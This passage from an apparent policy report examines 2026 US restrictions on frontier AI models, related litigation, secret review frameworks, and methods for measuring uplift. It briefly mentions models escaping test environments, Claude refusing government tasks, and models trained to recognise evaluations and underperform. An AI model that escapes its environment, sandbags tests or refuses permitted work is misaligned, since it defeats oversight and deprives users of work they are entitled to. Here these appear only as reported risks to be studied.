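Commerce had a stronger case with Anthropic's foreign engineers, at least those who handle the weights, because access to weights probably is a release. Yet those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted. The whole approach may also work poorly in practice. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

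Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the same law more openly. Once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in a temporary category of its list, so every developer would know the threshold.

### What the senators asked

On August 3, 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) sent nine requests to Lutnick and five other senior officials. The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns and wanted it to be able to act quickly. They objected that companies, customers and allies could not predict when it would act or on what grounds.

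The senators asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, what legal authority they have to restrict it, and which agencies and officials are responsible. The question about responsibility is fair, since the executive order gives the main role to the NSA but Commerce issued the June order. The senators also asked whether independent experts could help design the benchmarks.

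Their most detailed request was about what a company can do once officials act against it. They asked about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, protection for business secrets, deadlines, the standard for emergency action, ways to fix the problem, and appeal. They also asked for criteria for lifting a restriction. These would distinguish between an isolated bypass, a flaw the developer can fix, and a capability that is itself too dangerous. Such criteria would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the administration disagreed about which of the three Amazon had found.

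The senators also asked about demands that never become orders. On June 26, having just seen what happened to a competitor, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce issued no order, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal, and there was no formal order for a court or journalist to request. The senators asked what authority officials rely on when they press a developer to change a model, especially under threat of export controls, and how they keep a record that satisfies public records and freedom of information laws.

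The senators were less convincing on the harm already done. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) summarises their fear that businesses will move to Chinese models if American ones can become unavailable overnight. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. The rise shows what investors expected, but it doesn't show that customers switched.

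The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is unclear whether they received an answer, and as members of the minority party they could not compel one. About a week after the deadline, the 28 organisations behind the September letter were still asking for the voluntary framework's standards.

### The comparison with grounded aircraft

Stamos's comparison with a grounded Boeing describes aviation regulation at its best. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded similar aircraft the next day with a public directive that named the part and required an inspection. It approved the inspection method within three weeks, and the planes began to return to service.

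When the whole 737 MAX fleet was grounded in March 2019, the FAA gave the similarity between two fatal crashes as its reason, but Boeing did not yet know what it would have to change. The FAA published its proposed list of repairs in August 2020, took public comments, and let the aircraft fly again that November. An emergency order can therefore give a reason on the first day without including a complete repair plan.

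The comparison with grounding an aircraft fails in three ways. A grounding withdraws an approval based on written safety rules, and no such approval exists for a frontier model. Explaining how someone bypassed a model's safeguards may also help others do the same, a risk that doesn't arise when a regulator explains why a panel came loose. Finally, grounding an aircraft removes the danger to passengers, but when a government restricts one model, an attacker may switch to another with similar abilities.

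Aircraft repairs also usually last longer than fixes to AI models, because someone may find a new bypass the week after a developer blocks the old one. A rule that lets a model return to service once it is "fixed" must therefore define how much resistance to bypasses is enough.

### The supply-chain designation in court

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department went further in court than the June order did. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for Northern California suspended all three measures. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions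 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government had to show the court its reasons, and Lin called the record "slim". All of the reasoning was in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote three days after the public announcements. Michael was also negotiating the department's contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

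Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence, and in its later filings argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivery. Lin concluded that the original assessment contained a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked.

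Lin based the finding of retaliation mostly on the officials' own words and the timing. Michael's memo attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The punishment came the day after Amodei publicly explained why Anthropic would not drop its limits on military use. The department had accepted those limits for about two years and had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance in that time. Officials were also still trying to close a deal, which they would hardly have done if they really feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract that "we are very close here."

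Hegseth had also skipped safeguards inside the department. Department regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and the statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. He used Michael's assessment instead and simply asserted that no milder measures were available.

Lin required officials to notify the organisation, show it the unclassified material and let it answer in writing, unless the case was urgent. For example, a government can freeze a terrorist group's money without notice so that the group can't move it first. Secrecy did not justify skipping these steps here, because the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

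The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for a related case in Washington. That case concerned Hegseth's department's exclusion of Anthropic under a second procurement law. On September 25, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the department's concern. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure of Claude. Lin had considered similar episodes and found them minor. In one, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped solve the problem. The majority also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a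 contract term, and that it was enough to give prompt notice of the exclusion and then a fair chance to contest it. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The judges disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin applied a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier with firm views. The judges also drew opposite conclusions about the department's motives from much the same events. Lin's ruling is good evidence that officials wrote a thin justification after making their decision, but weaker evidence that American courts in general will protect a developer from such decisions.

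The June order has no equivalent public record, and a lawsuit might not have produced one. The government compiled its file on the designation to answer claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly does not apply to export controls. Timing is also an obstacle, since the June order lasted only 18 days and Lin's first injunction, which was fast for a federal court, came 17 days after Anthropic sued. Courts can expose a bad emergency decision and deter the next one, but a company that must get its product back within days needs a remedy inside the agency.

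### A workable emergency procedure

Congress has already written the outline of such a remedy. Under the procurement law in the D.C. Circuit case, an agency head must normally notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. If an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action, the agency head can act first, but must then give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable". For AI models that phrase is too loose, because a model can become outdated in a few months. A version with deadlines could work like this:

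1. A named official issues a written order that takes effect immediately. It identifies the model, the legal power and the ability that causes concern, and explains why a narrower step, such as blocking one type of request, would not be enough.
2. Within three days, the company receives full written reasons and all the unclassified evidence. Officials put any classified evidence in an annex for people with clearances.
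3. The company has a week to submit a technical rebuttal. Meanwhile, government testers who had no part in the decision try to reproduce the finding on the restricted model and on its competitors.
4. The order expires after 14 days unless a second official renews it in writing, answers the rebuttal and states what would end the restriction.
5. Within 90 days, the government publishes a report on the reasons, the tests and any settlement, leaving out details that would help attackers.

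Setting time limits matters more than the exact number of days. The second official and the separate testers are included because the person who wrote the Michael memo's assessment of the company's risk was also negotiating with the company.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received written reasons by Monday, June 15. The company could have submitted its comparison of eight models about a week later, instead of publishing it on June 30, and CAISI could have repeated the test. The order would have expired on June 26 unless renewed, so Fable 5 might have come back four days earlier than it did. That is a modest gain. More importantly, Congress and the public would later have learned whether the bypass was dangerous, which is still unknown.

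The main objection to notice is that it gives attackers time. This is a strong argument against warning the public before an order takes effect, and a fairly good one against announcing that a bypass exists before the developer has blocked it. It is much weaker against telling the developer, which is usually not the attacker and can often block the bypass faster than officials can. In the terrorist-finance example, by contrast, the organisation that receives the notice is the one that would move the money. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass in June. A developer might leak or stall, but under this procedure officials can switch the model off first and explain afterwards.

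An intelligence service that knows the order expires in two weeks can wait it out. If the danger remains, officials can renew the order, and writing down why should not take long. A greater risk is that renewal becomes routine, with the same paragraph pasted in every fortnight. Hegseth's letters to Congress already used boilerplate about milder measures, so the renewing official should have to answer the company's evidence point by point.

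Speed also depends on work that officials do beforehand. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that improvised decisions tend to rest on thin evidence and political chance. They want the government to build up its testing staff and protocols before the next scare. Without that preparation, testers could not realistically reproduce a finding in the week allowed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model may hesitate to tell officials, because the June order suggests that a crackdown could follow. A known procedure would make developers less afraid to report.

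A temporary order is useful only while someone can still switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies cannot be recalled, so officials would have to decide before release. The procedure also would not help a company that gives in to an informal request, such as a phone call. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without any order, and a stricter procedure might lead officials to make such requests more often. The government would at least need to record each request in writing and treat it as an order if it comes with a threat.

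## Published criteria for restricting a model

An emergency order can state what would end a restriction only if someone has already decided what level of danger is unacceptable. President Trump took a step toward this ten days before the June order by signing Executive Order 14409, which called for the NSA's threshold and the voluntary framework. The administration finished the framework by August but had not published it by mid-October.

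### What the executive order covers

The order's section on new models, section 3 in the Federal Register, covers only cyber risks. Agencies must test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the section. The order does not define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave the agencies until August 1 to do so.

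The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the design. A developer can ask during training whether its model is covered, before the government's review of up to 30 days begins. The developer and the government choose the "trusted partners", who get the model next and can use it to fix their own systems before attackers have anything similar. The order does not name these partners, but elsewhere it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help from covered models.

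The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, not from the public release as press reports often say, so the public may wait longer. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find some risks and that developers may decline to take part.

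The order does not say what happens if the testers find something alarming. No score leads to a delay, a narrower release or a withdrawal. The threshold determines which models officials will examine, but not which ones they will try to take off the market. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under it. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different law, seven weeks before the threshold was due.

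Early readers disagreed about how much the order would change. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described it as largely extending existing industry practice to more agencies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the review periods and the "trusted partners" tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Both may be right, since developers were already showing models to the government, but refusing an intelligence agency is harder when another department has just shut down a competitor's product.

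### What the order classifies

The order requires agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to assess models "and determine the threshold". The wording leaves unclear whether determining the threshold is part of the classified process or a separate task whose result officials may publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the threshold is classified too.

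Lawyers advising developers expected little openness in either case. Freshfields told clients that they would have "little visibility into where that line falls". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) added that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without telling the public or consulting anyone. A company's next model could be covered even if it is no more capable than the last one.

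The order does not classify the voluntary framework, which should contain rules for how the government will keep a developer's model confidential and secure, how it will guard against insider risk (an official with access who steals or leaks the model), and who may become a trusted partner. Axios noted that the order doesn't require anyone to publish these rules either, so the White House could decide whether to publish them.

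### How the framework stayed unpublished

On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", which was Saturday. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

White House staff went through the text with invited companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. This is slightly at odds with Gold's report that the administration generally excluded smaller firms, but it may have made a few exceptions. Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s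 AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The officials gave very little explanation. The official who spoke to Axios said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". With this remark, the official claimed a right to withhold the document but did not explain why it was withheld. The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Forlini could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, wanted to avoid outside experts' advice, or had some other motive.

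Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to a substantive argument at the Black Hat security conference in August, though he was talking about regulation in general. He said that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours and that the country needed "a flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information (CIO Dive, 2026). Officials can publish a flexible document and replace it when it goes out of date, even though AI does change fast enough to make detailed rules outdated quickly.

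Forlini reported that Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were good or even relevant.

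People in the industry warned that companies not briefed on the review might stay out because they knew too little about it, Semafor reported. The review is voluntary, so in this respect the secrecy works against the government's purpose.

Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the voluntary testing. This looks backwards for security, because nobody can recall these models once they are released. The administration wants the world to adopt American open models, which may explain the choice. Outsiders don't have the text, so they can't tell whether the exclusion has exceptions for very capable models.

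The table compares what outsiders can learn from the order and the press with what they would need the unpublished documents to find out.

| Question | Public answer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold; the NSA's director decides | The threshold and the tests |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model | What happens if testers need more time |
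| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and the government choose them, partly to protect critical infrastructure | Their names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| How will officials protect the model? | The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms | The terms |
| What about open-weight models? | The White House left them out of the testing | Whether there are exceptions |
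| Which results lead to a restriction? | The order gives none | Whether the framework gives any |

### The September letter

The 28 organisations that wrote to the president on September 9 wanted the framework published and developed "in a transparent manner". They sent copies to Lutnick, Cairncross, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and the leaders of both parties in Congress. Besides the groups already named, the signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Demand Progress, government watchdogs such as Common Cause and the Project On Government Oversight, the National Fair Housing Alliance, and Restore The Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance.

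Some signatories want opposite things from the framework. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, welcomed the executive order in June and urged Congress to "make these protections mandatory", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The R Street Institute also signed, and its scholar Thierer fears that the review is already effectively mandatory. Both sides need the framework's text to make their case. The request is more persuasive because it does not depend on any view of how strict the rules should be, but that may also be why the letter contains almost nothing about what good criteria would look like.

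The signatories did not define the standards, requirements, structure and operational details they wanted to see. Presumably they wanted to know what the government measures a model against, what a developer must hand over, which officials decide, and how the process runs from day to day. They also did not say who should decide which portions the government may withhold. If the White House decides this alone, it could publish a few harmless pages and claim to have complied.

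The letter also requests only the framework. The benchmark and the threshold are in the classified part of the order, so even if the White House granted the request in full, outsiders might still not know how good at hacking a model must be before the NSA gets involved.

The signatories' main argument is about accountability. The government will see powerful models before anyone else outside the developer, and they wrote in the ARI letter that this position carries "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The executive order grants no such power, but the June order showed that officials can find it in other laws, and early access would help them decide when to use it. Rocco's press release for ARI, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework Public*, goes further and calls the framework "the only federal check" on models before deployment.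 That is an overstatement, because CAISI had been testing unreleased models under its own agreements.

The letter's second argument, about competition, includes a fear of "regulatory capture", in which rules come to benefit the companies they are supposed to control. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument. A large laboratory that has seen the framework can schedule a launch around the government's 30 days, and the three laboratories that commented on the draft could try to change terms they disliked, but a competitor outside the process can do neither.

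There is no public evidence yet that a smaller company has lost business this way, and most are probably too far from the threshold to need the rules. Open-weight models are excluded, so their developers have no review to prepare for, but they cannot know how long the exclusion will last. The argument is strongest for a medium-sized company whose next model might be covered and whose investors want to know when it can go on sale.

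The signatories' point about Congress is timely because legislators are considering bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. To decide whether the voluntary approach is good enough, they would want to know what companies are asked to do and how many have joined. Officials could address this argument by briefing Congress in private, but the other two arguments require publication.

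It is unclear whether the White House ever replied. The framework was still unpublished a day later, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner listed the questions it left open. One was whether a developer in the programme may still share its models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on such sharing. Protect Democracy has separately sued to obtain the framework's text.

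### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign.

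The Accord calls for four layers of control inside each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

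The Accord covers more dangers than the executive order. It mentions biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and asks companies to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The Accord is public but doesn't supply the missing criteria. Mascellino's account of its terms includes no threshold or finding that would oblige a company to hold back a model. Trump called the document "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

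The September text set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

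Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also a little strange. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before there are fixed standards to audit against. This could be useful if auditors push for stricter standards, but it could also mean that they help to write the standards and then judge whether they are working.

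Only the plan for technical controls comes with a promise to announce anything. The reported commitments do not require companies to publish their minimum standards or the auditors' findings. If each company writes its own standards in private, the public will be unable to see the rules of six companies as well as the government's.

The task force might still produce something more useful. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. One of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, whose memo gave the reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A judge called that record "slim", which may lead him to value written criteria more than most officials do, though he may instead prefer not to be bound by any.

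### Would publication help developers and attackers?

A good argument for secrecy is that if a government publishes its criteria, developers can train their models to pass the tests, and attackers can learn which abilities the government fears most. Officials did not make this argument in the statements that reporters quoted. The risk varies greatly depending on whether the government publishes a threshold, a test method or the test questions.

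As a hypothetical example, the NSA could set a threshold under which a model is covered if, with its safeguards removed, it can build a complete working attack on fully updated, widely used software, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts. The method would specify how long each attempt lasts, what tools the model gets and who decides whether an attack worked. The test items would be the specific programs the model has to attack and the flaws in them.

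Publishing the threshold does little harm if it is based on a good test of hacking ability. A developer might deliberately keep its model just below the threshold, but the model would then be worse at hacking, which is what the government wanted. A threshold based on something other than the model's abilities is much easier to evade. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with a more efficient training method could stay under that number and still build a very capable model.

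Attackers would not learn much from a published threshold, because they can test released models themselves. Large developers also publish their own danger thresholds, so it is already public roughly where such limits fall. The rule still needs careful wording. If it named one type of power-station controller, readers might guess that the government considers those controllers easy to break into. A general term such as "widely used software" would not reveal a specific weakness.

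The objection is stronger against publishing the test method. A developer that knew every detail of the test environment could train a model to recognise it and perform badly there. A description of how the testers get around a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. The government could reasonably withhold both, but it could still publish the number of attempts, the time limit, the scoring rules and the general types of task.

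A threshold for restricting a model means very little unless the test method is published with it. Suppose a model succeeds in a quarter of attempts over the long run. In a test of only ten attempts, it has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least three times. If the threshold were three successes, two developers with identical models could get opposite answers from the NSA by chance, and neither would know why. Anyone who could read the method would quickly spot the problem and ask for more attempts.

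The objection is right about the test items. A developer would want a low score here, unlike on most AI benchmarks, so it could train the model to fail on the published programs while keeping the same skills everywhere else. Publication can also distort results without any cheating. If the items and their solutions spread online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model will look more dangerous than it is because it has memorized the answers. Worse, publishing an unrepaired flaw in real software helps attackers exploit it. The government should keep the items secret and replace them often. It could release old ones after the software's makers have fixed the flaws, so that outsiders can judge whether the test was sensible.

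Driving tests work in roughly this way. Learners know the rules of the road and how many mistakes they may make, but not the route the examiner will choose. The comparison doesn't extend to practice, because practising for the test makes a learner a safer driver, while training a model to fail certain questions leaves it as dangerous as before.

Hiding the threshold from the public also does little to prevent cheating. Only a developer can train a model to the test, and officials may already share their assessments with developers. Officials can reveal only the result and keep the questions secret, but then keeping the questions secret is what prevents cheating, and hiding the threshold as well adds almost no protection.

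Published criteria would make it harder for officials to act against a danger that nobody had foreseen. They would need an exception for such cases, with written reasons each time, or they would be tempted to stretch the criteria to fit. Some developers might also treat the threshold as permission and stop worrying about anything below it. Keeping the threshold secret may make careful companies more cautious, though careless ones can just as easily assume that they are below it.

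The objection about gaming does not apply to most of what the September coalition requested. The coalition asked for a list of responsible officials, a timetable and confidentiality terms, which would not help anyone train a model to pass the tests. It did not ask for the test questions. Only its request for "standards" comes close to sensitive material, and for those, officials could publish the threshold and an outline of the method.

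If a public rule like the one above had existed in June, the administration and Anthropic would still have disagreed that Friday afternoon. But both would have known to test over the weekend whether Fable 5 could build a complete attack by itself once someone had bypassed its safeguards.

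## What would count as scientific evidence of risk

A weekend of testing would have settled the June dispute only if both sides had trusted the test. The signatories of the June open letter wanted evaluations to be "scientific" but did not define the word. Researchers who study AI evaluations have been working on a definition, largely by borrowing from medicine and psychology, and most of what they ask for comes down to six requirements. Suppose officials fear that a new model could help a person with little training break into a hospital's computer network. A scientific test of that fear needs:

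1. A stated path to harm. The testers specify who the attacker is, what that person would do, and at which steps the model would help. An amateur needs different help from a foreign intelligence service.
2. A task that measures this help. Quiz questions about networks measure knowledge. Breaking into a realistic copy of a hospital's network comes much closer.
3. A comparison with the best other tools the attacker could get, including other models.
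4. A serious effort to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. Testers remove or bypass the safeguards, give the model tools, and try many ways of asking.
5. Enough attempts to tell a real difference from luck.
6. A report detailed enough for other scientists to repeat the test or find its mistakes.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways for testers to gather evidence of risk: automated tests; red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model; and uplift trials, in which researchers compare people given the model with people given only ordinary tools. Each method rests on a different assumption about who the attacker is. Results from a trial with novices, for instance, are weak evidence of what a skilled team could do.

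### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate with the best alternative. If people complete 80% of tasks with the model and 60% with the best alternative, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Organisations do not all use the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance, while Britain's AI Security Institute uses it for help with real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. An official who puts their figures side by side may be comparing different things.

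The numbers in the following example are invented. Testers give ten hacking tasks to people with a new model and ten to people with the best alternative. The first group completes 8 and the second 6, so the uplift is 20 points. But with so few tasks, luck could easily account for two extra successes. A 95% interval gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. If the two success rates are p and q, and each group attempts n tasks, the interval is approximately:

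(p − q) ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

With ten tasks each, the square root is 0.2 and the interval runs from about −19 to +59 points. If each group attempts 200 tasks and succeeds at the same rates, the square root falls to about 0.045 and the interval narrows to about +11 to +29. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and it is rough with only ten tasks per group. A more careful method gives −19 to +52 for the small test, which also includes zero.

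An official who has only the small test can't tell whether the model helps attackers a great deal, makes no difference, or hinders them. It would be a mistake to restrict the model because "uplift was 20 points", or for the developer to announce "no significant uplift" as if the test had found the model safe. Someone should run a larger test, and if there is no time for one, officials should admit that they are deciding on other grounds.

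The large test supports the conclusion that, on these tasks, the model gives people help they could not get elsewhere, probably worth between 11 and 29 points. Whether that justifies a restriction depends on the threshold set in the criteria. The model exceeds a limit of 10 points, but even with 200 tasks per group, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it exceeds a limit of 15.

Published criteria should therefore state both how much uplift is too much and how sure officials must be. A rule could restrict a model only when the whole interval lies above the limit, which gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. Or it could restrict a model unless the whole interval lies below the limit. Under the second rule, the small test would lead to a restriction, giving the developer a good reason to pay for a larger one.

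The choice of what to compare a model with matters as much as the number of tasks. The June signatories wrote that other models could do the same as Fable 5, in effect claiming that its uplift over those models was close to zero. But comparing each model only with the latest competitor can hide a large change over time. If five successive models each add 10 points, no single increase looks alarming, yet the fifth model gives attackers 50 points more than they had at the start. Testers should compare a new model both with its competitors and with a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without AI.

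Many studies report a ratio instead of a difference. A fourfold improvement could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish the scores of people alone, the model alone and the two together, along with the ratio and its interval. Readers could then work out whichever measure they need.

### Benchmarks and developers' reports

Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat on each new model than trials with people, so developers use them often, but their quality is uneven. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most gave no indication of how much chance could have affected the scores. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark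 measured what its designers said it did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covered benchmarks of every kind, most of which had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Still, tests that companies write in-house and keep partly secret are unlikely to be much better than tests that passed a conference's peer review.

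A reader can judge a test only if the developer describes it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist of 28 questions for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some questions are basic, such as which version of the model the developer tested, how many items the test contained, and which safeguards were on. Others are harder for a company to answer comfortably:

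- Which results would rule the dangerous capability in or out?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

One of the checklist's examples shows why such detail is needed. OpenAI changed a public benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody can compare the scores with other published ones without knowing exactly what changed.

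McCaslin and colleagues also suggest a practical way to handle details that are dangerous to publish. The developer leaves them out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement. Several developers already share many such details with outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

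STREAM's main limitation is that it grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could describe a bad test perfectly and get full marks. Applying the checklist to governments would still be useful. Most of the questions would also suit a cyber test with little change.

### Trials with people

Until recently, uplift trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier ones, including a comparison of 15 teams, an Anthropic trial with 30 experts and a laboratory study with eight people. All three found no significant uplift or no evidence of it, but trials this small could easily miss a large effect.

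*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for the research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

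Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was about −1 percentage point, and the formula above gives a rough interval of −9 to +6 points. The result is much less certain as a ratio, since AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. There were signs that AI helped. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group got through, and 69% of that group managed to grow cells, against 55% of the others. Even the difference in cell growth falls well short of the strict standard of proof that *Principles and Guidelines for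 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help novices enormously, but they may still have helped somewhat.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' chats and notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offered another explanation for the result, which many people had taken to mean that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. One task required choosing the right DNA fragments from a set of 17, which is done entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right ones, but many had also requested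 wrong ones, and 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did.

Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial offers less reassurance about current models. The researchers could not establish how many of the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, so only a new trial can measure the uplift today.

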